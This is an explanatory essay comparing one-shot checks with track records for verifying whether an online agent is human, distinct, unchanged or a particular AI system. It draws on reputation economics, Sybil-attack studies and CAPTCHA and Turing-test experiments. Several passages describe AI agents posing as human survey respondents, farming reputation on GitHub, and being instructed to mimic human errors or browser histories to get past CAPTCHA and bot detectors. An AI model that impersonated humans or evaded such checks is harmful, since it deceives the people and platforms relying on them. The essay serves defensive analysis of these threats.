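# Track records and one-shot checks as ways to verify who or what an agent is

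## What are the two ways of verifying an agent, and what questions can they answer?

Verifying an agent means establishing who or what is at the other end of an online connection. The agent may be a person or an AI agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and observes the result. Marketplaces, banks, polling firms and private users all face this problem because they see only an account name and some messages. A person with one account, a person with forty and a piece of software can all produce much the same messages.

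A verifier can check an agent once, by setting a puzzle, inspecting a passport or demanding a cryptographic signature, or it can review the account's record over months or years, including what other people have said about it. Most working systems do both. For example, an online marketplace may check a seller's bank details once and then collect ratings for as long as the seller trades. The two methods yield different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from using one kind to settle a question that only the other can settle.

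### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether an account is "real" may mean any of four things.

Even the question "Is this a human?" is ambiguous. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a way for websites to check that a person with an identity document vouches for the browser or other program making a request. Passing this check doesn't show whether the person or the program wrote any particular line. The check is enough for a site that only wants to keep out unattended bots, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know what a human thinks.

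*Is it one distinct person?* A thousand human-run accounts on a forum may belong to a thousand people or to fifty. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines a personhood credential as a digital proof that an issuer has verified its holder as a person, without showing which person, and limits each eligible person to one credential per issuer. Somebody who qualifies with three issuers can therefore hold three credentials, and a site that accepts all three has to allow for that. Phone numbers and email addresses are weaker evidence of distinctness because one person can too easily collect many. *Clear Human Web* classifies some newer designs as attesting only a scarce relationship, such as a subscription or a phone contract, but the same person can pay for a second subscription.

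*Is it the same party as before?* Answering this doesn't require knowing the party's name. A shopkeeper can recognise a regular customer for years without learning who she is. Online, a login usually takes the place of recognition. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard on the subject, describes a successful login as reasonable assurance that today's visitor is the one who came last time. Strictly, the login shows only that the visitor controls a secret, such as a password or a key. The standard's protections are meant to prevent theft, not to stop an owner from willingly giving the secret to someone else, because very few technical controls can detect that.

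*Which AI system is it?* Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, point out that a law can require a company to tell people they are dealing with an AI, as the European Union's AI Act does, but people may still not know which AI it is. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from programs, is meant to detect a non-human, not identify it. A proof of personhood shows that someone is a unique human, and user accounts only separate one customer's AI systems from another's. Verifiers may also need more or less specific answers. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish between the trained model, the agent (a particular deployment of a model with its own instructions and permissions), and the process currently running on a machine. Two companies can deploy the same model as agents that behave quite differently, so the model's name only partly identifies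 an agent.

The four answers vary independently. For example, a program that has posted under the same key for five years is the same party as before, but it is not human. A verified, distinct human may have bought the account recently and so not be the same party as before.

### One-shot checks and track records

A one-shot check is a test or proof that some property holds at a single moment, such as a CAPTCHA, an identity document check or a signed credential. A person who solves a CAPTCHA at 9:02 can hand the session to a program at 9:03, even though the check was accurate. Otsuka and colleagues note that an AI agent can likewise authenticate correctly and then immediately act outside its mandate, because hostile text has rewritten its goals or because its behaviour has drifted between versions. Personhood credentials have the same weakness, so Adler and colleagues require them to expire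 or their holders to re-authenticate at intervals, which limits the damage from theft and transfer. Monthly checks are better than a single check, but the weeks between them are still unobserved.

A track record is the conduct observed under one identifier over time, plus any ratings based on that conduct. An identifier is a lasting label to which a record or credential is attached, such as an account name, a key, a wallet address or an AI agent's registered name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, distinguishes reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust is the private threshold a delegator sets for a particular job. An agent with an excellent history can still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous task. Its history is also evidence only about the kind of work it contains, and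 an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs.

A track record cannot directly establish what kind of thing earned it. An AI that pays on time, keeps its promises and answers politely will earn good ratings and deserve them. Five years without complaints is therefore evidence of good conduct, but not evidence that the agent is human. It is easier to infer from a record that an agent is software. An account that posts every ninety seconds through the night for a month is probably software, whereas one that posts at human hours could be a person or a program with a timer.

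| Question | What a one-shot check can show in principle | What a track record can show in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a human? | That a person passed the test, or satisfied an issuer, at that moment | Very little, since software can behave well too; some patterns give software away |
| Is it one distinct person? | That the holder has only one credential from this issuer | Little; suspiciously similar records can expose one party behind several accounts, but different records do not prove different people |
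| Is it the same party as before? | That the visitor controls the same secret | What the party did before, and whether its conduct has changed abruptly |
| Which AI system is it? | Which software is running now, if a trustworthy source signs a statement to that effect (an attestation) | Hints from behaviour, plus whatever name the account uses for itself |

The two methods depend on each other when the question is whether an agent is the same one as before. A track record is useful only if something links today's visitor to it, normally a login, which is a one-shot check. The login is useful in turn because it links the visitor to a record. Logging in to an account opened this morning doesn't link the visitor to any earlier history.

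### The label and what runs behind it

When an identifier belongs to a person, the main uncertainty is who holds the password. With an AI agent, it is also uncertain which configuration is behind the identifier. The configuration is the model, instructions, tools and stored memory that produce the agent's behaviour. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, the model does the planning, software called a harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a further layer, the scaffold, supplies tools and modules such as memory. An operator can replace any of these parts without changing the agent's name.

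In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) call the identifier the "container". They argue that existing identification schemes verify the container but not the configuration, which determines behaviour.

An agent's track record can mislead if the agent keeps its name while its model, instructions and tools change. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put an AI agent named Claudius in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, and let employees talk it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic wrote that, if it were going into the vending business, it would not hire Claudius. For the second phase, the company kept the name but moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions, and gave it new tools, including a customer database and a web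 browser. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. An employer who then rejected Claudius because of its first-phase record would have judged it too harshly. The error could also run the other way, since an operator could quietly put a cheaper and worse model behind a well-regarded name.

Whether Claudius was "the same agent" throughout depends on what the person asking wants to know. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define the lasting agent as its identity data, its memory and its body of code, prompts and tools, with the model as a replaceable part. They note that a user may still regard an agent as the same one after its model has changed. Hu and colleagues hold that changing the model, the tools or the instructions each produces a behaviourally distinct entity under the same name. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Zhao and Zhao's tests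 support only mechanical continuity, meaning that memory and unfinished tasks survive the move, and they say this does not establish equivalent behaviour. Anyone consulting a track record is trying to predict behaviour, so mechanical continuity is not enough. One has to measure what the agent does after the swap, as *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) argues.

In ordinary identity systems, an identifier belongs to one entity and nobody reassigns it. But software is easy to copy, and Zhao and Zhao note that if someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies carry the same identifier. Each copy could then claim the agent's entire earlier record.

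Besides a label and a configuration, an AI agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and whom others can hold to account for it. In the Claudius case, everyone involved knew that Anthropic ran the experiment throughout, with its partner Andon Labs. On an open market, the link between agent and operator may be missing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of reputation among AI agents, examines markets where an operator can abandon an agent's identity after misconduct and create a new one at little cost. A record attached only to the abandoned identity then has no effect on the operator who profited.

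### Sybil attacks and takeovers

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating many identifiers. The attack defeats any safeguard that relies on counting independent participants. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) discusses networks that keep copies of data on several machines for safety, where what appear to be several machines may be one machine using several identifiers.

A takeover is a change in who or what controls an identifier while its record stays in place. It can happen when someone steals a password, buys an account, or manipulates the agent, for example by planting text that redirects an AI agent when it reads it.

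By this definition, Anthropic's change of models was not a takeover, because the same company kept control of the name. But a stranger reading the record would have had trouble telling it from a takeover.

### Two cases

The first example is a survey firm deciding whether a respondent is a person. The firm runs a survey panel, a managed pool of people with lasting accounts whom it invites to many surveys and pays for their answers. One account has belonged to the panel for three years. Someone showed an identity document when the account joined, its replies are prompt, and its answers about age, job and household have never contradicted one another. Humanity matters most to the firm, because its clients are paying for human opinions. Distinctness matters nearly as much, because a person with ten accounts counts ten times in the results. Sameness matters when the firm compares this year's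 answers with last year's.

A synthetic respondent, an AI agent that answers surveys while posing as a person, could build up the same tidy history if it were given a fixed life story to stick to. The identity document shows only that a person joined three years ago, and that person may since have handed the questionnaires over to software. Evidence is needed to determine whether long-running panels keep such respondents out.

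The other case is a business deciding whether to hire an unfamiliar AI agent. Hu and colleagues give the example of an agent that offers to execute a series of financial transactions. Suppose a company finds one that will check and pay its suppliers' invoices, under a registered name with four hundred favourable ratings. The agent is openly software, so there is no need to check whether it is human. The company needs to know which system it is dealing with, whether the configuration that earned the ratings is the one now on offer, and who the operator is if money goes missing. It also needs to know whether the raters are distinct, because the operator might have posted all four hundred ratings.

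If the agent were the company's own, its engineers could inspect it directly. Reid and colleagues put dealings like this one, with strangers' agents on public infrastructure, in a separate tier, where no central authority governs both sides and an organisation's usual controls are only partly available. The company has only what the operator chooses to disclose, what a third party will sign, and the ratings.

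The survey firm can also tolerate more error than the business. It makes thousands of small decisions, and a few synthetic respondents in a sample of two thousand may do little harm, whereas the business makes one decision and then gives the agent access to its bank account.

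## When does a long record prove more than a single test?

A long record proves more than a single test when each entry gave a faker a new chance to fail and took time, effort or money to produce. Many long records meet neither condition. For example, an account that passes the same puzzle every week for a year may be no better verified than it was after the first week.

### What one pass is worth

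Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio. Here it is the probability of a result if a human runs the account, divided by its probability if an AI agent does. A ratio above 1 favours a human, a ratio below 1 favours an agent, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. The verifier multiplies her earlier odds that a human runs the account by this ratio to get her new odds.

Suppose AI agents run 5% of a site's accounts, and humans pass its check 95% of the time. Suppose also that agents pass 99.8% of the time, the rate at which an AI agent built to take surveys passed such checks in one experiment. Out of 10,000 accounts, 9,025 of the 9,500 humans and 499 of the 500 agents pass. Agents therefore make up 499 of the 9,524 accounts that passed, or about 5.2%, so passing the check slightly raises the probability that an account is run by an agent. The likelihood ratio for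 human over agent is 0.95 divided by 0.998, or about 0.95.

If the agents had passed only 10% of the time, 50 of them would have got through, and the probability that someone who passed was an agent would have fallen to about 0.55%. The puzzle and the humans are the same in both cases, so an unchanged check loses value as agents get better at passing it.

Failure is more informative here than success. Only one agent fails, compared with 475 humans, so a failure multiplies the odds that the test-taker is human by 25. A site could hardly use this, though, because it would have to admit people who got the answer wrong, and agents would soon learn to get it wrong too.

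### When repetition adds evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply when the observations are independent. Suppose a sign is twice as common among humans as among agents. One such sign is weak evidence, but ten independent ones have a combined ratio of 1,024, which raises odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a human to more than 19,000 to 1.

Independence means that if the account is an agent, passing one check must not make it any likelier to pass the next. Checks of the same kind badly violate this condition. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all agents run on old models that always fail a puzzle and half run on new models that always solve it. One pass then has a ratio of 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9. A verifier who treated ten passes as independent would raise 1.9 to the tenth power and get about 613. But an agent that solves the puzzle once solves it every time, so the chance that an agent passes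 all ten is still one half, while the chance that a human does is only about 60%. The true ratio is about 1.2, so ten passes are weaker evidence of a human than one.

With the 99.8% agents it gets worse, and ten straight passes raise the probability of an agent from 5% to nearly 8%.

Observations of different kinds add more than repeated observations of the same kind. If a parcel reached the account holder at a street address, a colleague spoke to him by phone and somebody met him at a conference, software would have needed three different tricks to produce the same record. These observations still aren't fully independent, since one human accomplice could supply all three.

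Ratings raise the same problem, because the invoice-paying agent's operator may have written all four hundred of them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public system on several blockchains in which AI agents register names and collect feedback. On Base, one of those blockchains, they flagged 90.6% of reviewers as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour. Removing those reviewers' feedback left 86.8% of the rated agents with no valid feedback.

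### The two jobs of a record

A track record helps a stranger predict what its holder will do and gives the holder something to lose. Hu and colleagues call reputation both an informational device and a sanctioning institution. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* distinguishes two problems that these functions address. An Airbnb host may already know that the flat is defective and hide it, or the quality of the stay may depend on actions that the guest can't observe. Past ratings expose the bad flat, while the prospect of future ratings gives the host a reason to clean it.

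On eBay, the incentive to behave well seems to have mattered more than the exposure of bad sellers, at least in one episode. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) examined a change that made buyers' reports on sellers more accurate. Bad sellers didn't leave the site at a higher rate afterward. More of them should have left if the change had mainly exposed them. The poorly rated ones improved, though they still trailed the others.

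#### Prediction

To predict conduct, one has to turn a pile of good and bad outcomes into an expected rate of good ones. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed this formula:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula initially treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on each outcome. The added numbers act as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer scores 0.5. Seven good dealings and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8, a little below the raw proportion of 0.875 because the record is short. A hundred good dealings and no bad ones give 0.99.

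Jøsang and Ismail require the feedback to be independent, so that nobody's opinion counts twice. They also let a system discount each rating by the reputation of whoever gave it. A rater with no record then has no weight, so four hundred ratings from accounts opened yesterday would leave the invoice agent at 0.5.

The basic formula assumes that each party's probability of success never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). But people change, and so do AI agents when their operators swap the underlying model. Jøsang and Ismail address this with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old totals each time a new rating arrives. With a factor of 1, all past ratings keep their full weight, and with a factor of 0, only the latest rating counts.

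Suppose a seller has 25 good dealings and then cheats five customers in a row. If old dealings keep their full weight, the score is still 0.81, so a long record can shield a thief who has taken over the account. If each new dealing multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9, the score falls to 0.56. But with that factor no score can rise above about 0.92, because old evidence eventually loses weight as fast as new evidence adds it. A seller with twenty years of clean dealing then scores about the same as one with forty clean recent sales.

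A record predicts only dealings like those in it, and fraudsters can exploit this too. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying. Weighting each rating by the value of the deal would make a hundred honest postcard sales count for little when the seller offers a six-figure painting. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, worry that AI agents could similarly build up an overall score in one field and abuse it in another, so they propose a separate score for each topic.

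#### Incentive

The incentive to stay honest depends on whether future deals are worth more than the gain from one betrayal. Say a seller makes $20 on each honest deal, and after each deal there is a 95% chance of another. The seller can expect 19 more deals (0.95 divided by 0.05), worth $380. If buyers desert anyone who cheats, a seller who cares only about money stays honest as long as cheating brings in less than $380 more than an honest deal would. The record therefore protects a customer with a $100 order but not one who prepays $5,000.

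A good record can show past honesty without giving an agent a reason to stay honest. A trader with a spotless record who is about to retire, for example, has nothing to lose by cheating.

### Why the incentive fails near the end

The retiring trader is an instance of an old problem in game theory. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle of the economist Reinhard Selten's. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in one town after another a competitor decides whether to open. The store can fight with a price war, which costs it money, or give in. Selten showed that if everyone is rational and knows everyone's payoffs, the store won't fight even in the early towns, where it would have the most competitors left to frighten off. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the store gives in. The competitor in the second-to-last town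 works this out and opens too, since no fight there could change what happens in the last. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so the store never builds a reputation for toughness.

Kreps and Wilson instead assume that the competitors see a slight chance that this store enjoys a price war. A store that doesn't enjoy it then has a reason to fight anyway, because giving in once would permanently reveal that it doesn't.

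Even a small chance that the store likes fighting can keep competitors out. Let b, a number between 0 and 1, be what a competitor gains by opening unopposed, and 1 − b what it loses if the store fights. A competitor with n towns still to play, including its own, stays out whenever the probability that the store likes fighting exceeds bⁿ. If b is one half and ten towns remain, a chance of one in a thousand is enough, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024. In the last few towns, the doubt is no longer enough. A store that dislikes fighting begins to give in, at random at first, and its reputation collapses.

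Economists have used the same reasoning to explain reputations for cooperation. A dishonest seller has good reason to behave well while many deals lie ahead, but less reason as the last one approaches, and the seller usually knows when that will be while the buyers don't.

The store's competitors could see every move, but buyers often can't tell what a seller did, because a missing parcel may mean theft or a careless courier. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that, under this kind of uncertainty, nobody can forever keep a reputation for acting against their own short-term interest, even in a relationship with no end date. Once buyers are nearly sure that a seller is honest, they blame a small lapse on bad luck, and the seller's reputation suffers almost no damage. The seller therefore keeps lapsing, and buyers eventually learn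 what sort of seller they have. The paper concludes that lasting reputations need something that keeps renewing buyers' doubt, such as a real possibility that the seller has changed.

A forgetting factor should help keep a single failure from being lost in a long record, because it limits the total weight of past ratings. In the beta formula, one bad rating after a thousand good ones lowers the score from 0.999 to 0.998. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the same rating lowers it from about 0.92 to 0.83.

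Evidence from eBay fits both parts of this story. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed sellers' histories and found that the first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a weekly decline of 8%, so sellers had something to lose. Later negatives arrived 25% faster and had much less effect. Just before sellers left the site, they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. This could mean that they cheated on their way out, or that illness or a failing business ruined their service and then drove them off. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

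### What free names cost honest newcomers

The $380 calculation assumed that a cheat loses all future earnings. A cheat who can open a new account right away loses only the difference between what they would have earned under the old name and what they will earn under the new one. That difference is zero if strangers treat newcomers as well as veterans.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out the consequences in a model where a large population plays in rounds. Players are paired at random each round, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheats get 0, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of every name. After each round, a fixed fraction of players leaves and newcomers replace them.

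When nobody can change names, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. This stops working when name changes are free. In theory, players could still sustain cooperation by agreeing that if anyone cheats, everyone stops cooperating, but then a single typing error or malicious player would end cooperation for the whole society.

A sturdier convention is "paying your dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats, at least some of the time. Under this convention, nobody drops a bad name to start over, because they would be treated as a newcomer again.

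If a tenth of the players leave each round, their formulas imply that veterans must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer can then expect to lose about one unit in the first round, roughly what a round of cooperation is worth. Players who stay win back about half of that by cheating later newcomers, but those who leave early don't. Over an average stay of ten rounds, each player earns about half a unit less than the ten that full cooperation would bring.

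That's a loss of around 5%, and Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable arrangement does substantially better. An agent that starts again under a new identity has to lose at least as much as it gained by cheating, and the least wasteful way to ensure this is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Honest newcomers bear this loss too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have returned under new identities.

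Dues take many forms. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped to known buyers at once but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear, and playing-card traders who required the person without a reputation to send his card first. They also describe an online support group for parents of premature babies, where a girl who said she was 15 turned out to be an impostor. Members began checking that everyone really was the parent of a premature baby, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

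Barriers can also rise until newcomers can't start building a record on a project. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, lets strangers propose changes to a project through "pull requests". Geerling, who manages more than 300 such projects, reports in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that low-quality AI submissions have become so common that GitHub added a way to turn pull requests off entirely. A project that does so also blocks useful first fixes from beginners.

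Friedman and Resnick consider charging for names instead. Anyone can be honest once, but a cheat would have to pay for a new name after each offence. However, people differ in wealth. In their example, rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. A fee that would deter a rich player from cheating would have to exceed 100 units, but the whole game is worth only about 10 to a poor player, who would stay away.

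Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted body gives each person at most one such name for each community, using a cryptographic technique that stops the issuer from learning which name went to whom. Players who use these names commit to keeping them, and cooperation recovers in full without anyone revealing a legal identity. These identifiers are very close to personhood credentials. The one-shot check when a person joins makes the later record meaningful, because the person can't escape a bad record by taking a new name. The scheme weakens if one person can borrow or buy other people's identities to collect extra names, and they were counting on people being very reluctant to lend theirs.

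### The cost of faking each

A faker has to beat a test once per account, and software that has beaten it for one account can beat it for the next with almost no extra effort. Faking a record takes continued work, because each false account needs its own history, phone number and plausible habits for as long as the record runs.

AI agents weaken this argument, because many records consist of small dealings that software can produce very fast. People were padding records before agents did. In June 2024, Pursell (2024) passed on a warning in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* that accounts were commenting on or approving closed GitHub discussions. An AI agent called Kai Gritun did real work instead. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, its account was created on 1 February 2026, and within two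 weeks it opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects. Several major projects accepted its changes. The agent then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work and cited the accepted changes as proof of competence.

Some of that proof was sound, since the code was good enough to merge. But the merged code was weak evidence of how the agent would behave with money or access, and two weeks is too short to show whether an agent behaves consistently. An account's age is harder to fake than its number of dealings, because a year-old account takes a year to create. However, someone can age fifty accounts at the same time.

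When software pays software, a transaction can cost almost nothing. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million payments that buyers made to online services over 157 days through x402, an automatic payment system. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. At that price, 400 purchases cost $4. An operator who owns both the buyer and the seller loses only the transaction fees. For ERC-8004 ratings, Xiong and colleagues estimate that the median cost of building up or ruining an agent's reputation is between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain.

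Ramji and colleagues try to make faking a record more expensive. Their method starts from the sellers a buyer has already paid, finds other customers of those sellers, and looks at where else those customers spend. A faker can appear in that network only by spending real money with a seller the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, forging a high rating cost 20% of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9% under a common rule that counts shared customers. The method's top-ranked seller was the one a buyer went to next in 23.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by raw popularity.

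The percentage makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Across the whole dataset the average buyer spent about $37, and a fifth of that is $7.50, which is plenty of protection for one-cent purchases but very little for large ones. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an agent that uses a public score directly to decide how much to pay can put an unlimited sum at risk, because nothing ties the sum to what the score cost to forge. Several impossibility results show that Sybil attacks can't be completely prevented, so a sensible buyer keeps the amount at risk below the cost of forging the score.

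The budget below illustrates that price for someone who runs 50 false accounts on a marketplace or survey panel, with records that take a year to build.

| Item | Cost over one year |
|---|---|
| Setting up 50 accounts at $20 each | $1,000 |
| Phone numbers, internet connections and AI use, at $10 per account per month | $6,000 |
| Supervision, two hours a week at $30 an hour | $3,120 |
| Total | $10,120 |

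Fifty passes of a one-shot test at 50 cents each would cost $25, so the records cost about 400 times as much. If the platform closes 20 of the accounts just before the faker uses them to steal, the remaining 30 must bring in about $337 each to cover the $10,120 budget. The scheme loses $4,120 if the faker steals $200 through each remaining account, but makes almost $35,000 if the faker steals $1,500 through each.

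Accounts on a survey panel also earn a little along the way. If each of the 50 accounts earns $4 a week, together they take in $10,400 over the year, which covers the cost of building the records before the faker steals anything. A record of paid work can therefore cost a faker nothing, provided the software does the work well enough to get paid.

The platform can respond by asking for longer records or by getting better at spotting linked accounts. Ignoring weekly earnings, a second year of upkeep and supervision raises the break-even point for 30 surviving accounts from $337 to about $641 each, but it makes every honest newcomer wait another year. Catching 45 of the 50 accounts in the first year raises the break-even point to $2,024 per surviving account and doesn't burden honest newcomers unless the platform closes some of their accounts by mistake.

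## Can a single check still show that someone is human?

The 50 cents per pass in that comparison is far too high for an ordinary CAPTCHA. Solving services charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand, so fifty passes cost 25 cents at most. Checks that involve a document or a body cost more to beat, but they too show only that a person took part at the time. That person may have nothing to do with what the account does afterwards.

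### Puzzles

A CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor can do something its designers believe software can't, such as reading warped letters or sliding a puzzle piece into its gap. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) put login pages behind four widely used defences and tested seven commercial solving services, with 100 attempts for each service on each page it supported. An attempt counted as a pass only if the company behind the defence accepted it. All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2, Google's "I'm not a robot" box with its picture grids, on every attempt. Only two supported hCaptcha, a rival product. Both passed its easy puzzles every time. On the hard ones, one passed every time and the other passed 58% of the time.

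Some CAPTCHA-solving services answered in under ten seconds, which suggests software. Others took from 40 seconds to more than two minutes, which would be consistent with a paid worker. If a worker did solve the CAPTCHA, the check was right that a human was present, but that person works for the solving service and never uses the account.

AI agents that solve the puzzles themselves do less well. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight general-purpose models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Four transcribed distorted text perfectly. Across all ten kinds, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% and the worst averaged 9.4%. Clicking icons in a given order was hardest for the best models, and Opus got 55.5% of those puzzles right. On harder versions of five of the kinds, Opus's average fell to 62%.

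If humans pass a check 95% of the time, a pass favours a human over an agent that passes 90% of the time by only 1.06 to 1, and over one that passes 62% of the time by 1.5 to 1. Sites also allow retries, and an agent with a 62% chance of passing each independent try has about a 95% chance of passing within three tries.

The models in that test already have stronger successors, and specialised training also helps. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), a model trained on CAPTCHAs had the best overall score across seven puzzle types. Designers can make the puzzles harder, but only as long as people can still solve them.

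### Conversation

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and then say which is which. On the usual reading, the machine passes if judges are right no more than half the time, which is how often they would be right by guessing.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment of this kind with nearly 500 people, who chatted with both parties at once on a split screen. The researchers gave some models a persona, meaning detailed instructions to play a particular human character. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit, which Turing never asked for, and kept the players in separate rooms. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) had 36 judges send written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers expected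 the model to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language.

| Model and instructions | Conditions | Judges who picked the right human | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | English, 5 minutes | 27% | UC San Diego |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | English, 5 minutes | 64% | UC San Diego |
| GPT-5 with a persona | English, 15 minutes | 41% | Temtsin and colleagues |
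| ChatGPT 5.2, playing a role it wrote for itself | Finnish, no time limit | 47%, with another 8% undecided | Segersven and Henttonen |
| GPT-4-Turbo posing as a student | English, no time limit | 97% | Temtsin and colleagues |

Temtsin and colleagues conclude from the last row that it is premature to say language models pass the test, and they suspect that short games explain the earlier successes. But GPT-4-Turbo is much older than the other models in the table, and in their own data game length had no detectable effect on whether the judge was right. The model and its instructions seem a more likely explanation. The Finnish result is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 36 judges the true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds.

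The Finnish judges also gave a reason after each answer, so Segersven and Henttonen could see which clues misled them. Judges who went by language were wrong more often than right. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but the model writes it well. Questions about known limits of language models worked best, though judges tried them in only 24 of 178 rounds. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

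Trained software judges are better than people at telling humans from AI. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reports 72,191 trials with 1,916 human judges, in which even simple trained classifiers beat the humans. Part of that advantage came from the training, since the human judges had none. Ordinary chatbots are poor detectors. In *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), seven of them acting as judges spotted only three AI participants in 98 tests.

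A spoken conversation could still reveal a machine in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), no system that converses directly in speech passed as human. Judges recognised real people as human in up to 87% of English conversations but only 70% of Chinese ones, so a check that relied on such judgements would turn away many real callers. Judges with the most experience of AI were right 78.8% of the time, against 64.2% for those with the least.

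All these judges knew that a machine might be in the conversation, and in the Turing tests they could compare it with a real person side by side. Someone who gets a message from a stranger usually has neither advantage.

### Asking for human mistakes

If software now does well on almost any question a verifier can ask, the verifier could look for answers that are too good. In *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, a comment in *Nature*, Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026) argue that researchers should base bot detection on the limits of human reasoning and stop relying on the weaknesses of AI. This means setting tasks that people reliably get wrong.

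Suppose that 80% of people give the same wrong answer to a trick question, while an AI agent gives it 1% of the time. A person is then 80 times as likely as the agent to make that mistake. A site could ask ten such questions and admit anyone who made at least five of the expected mistakes. This would let in almost no agents and, if people's mistakes were independent across questions, more than 99% of humans.

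But an operator who knows about the trick can tell the agent to make the mistake 80% of the time, which brings the ratio down to 1. Conversation tests suggest that such instructions can work but need care. Ben Bergen, one of the San Diego researchers, says the models won because they made mistakes like a human would, and without the persona GPT-4.5 passed as the human only half as often. Temtsin and colleagues also told their model to make frequent grammatical errors, but 36 of 37 judges still recognised it as a machine. Neither experiment tested errors of reasoning, for which an agent would need to know which mistake people make and how often.

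Combinations of mistakes should be harder to copy than single ones. Someone who has studied statistics may avoid all ten traps, and a tired respondent makes more mistakes towards the end. An agent that chose its errors at random could match the human error rate on each question and still produce a combination that few people would. Detecting this takes many questions and good data on real people, and the agent's operator can get the same data by paying people to answer. Honest people can also fail the check, since a statistician who answers all ten questions correctly looks like a machine, and trying again won't help her.

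### Typing, mouse movement and the browser's past

Behavioural checks examine how a visitor acts on the page, including their typing rhythm, mouse path and browser. Song and colleagues tested a simple version on eight of their ten puzzles by requiring a plausible trail of clicks and drags along with the right answer. Opus's score fell from 88% to 23.8%. The best model under this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

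Those agents had no special training in moving like a person. Ousat and colleagues cite older work in which software that learned humanlike mouse movements got past Google's reCAPTCHA v3 in 97.4% of trials. v3 scores each visit from 0 to 1 without showing a puzzle, and by default a site admits visitors who score above 0.5. Ousat and colleagues detected one of the four defences on 35,786 sites, two-thirds of which used v3.

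The solving services passed v3 only 23% of the time on average. To find out what the score depends on, Ousat and colleagues ran four AI agents in four browser set-ups, 20 times each. Every agent scored 0.1, and v3 refused it, in the agent's own built-in browser, in ordinary Chrome with private browsing, and in Chrome with a newly created Google account. In Chrome with a Google account that had years of normal use or at least an established history, successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0, and the few failures came from agents that didn't finish filling in the form. Changing an agent's language model did not change the verdict.

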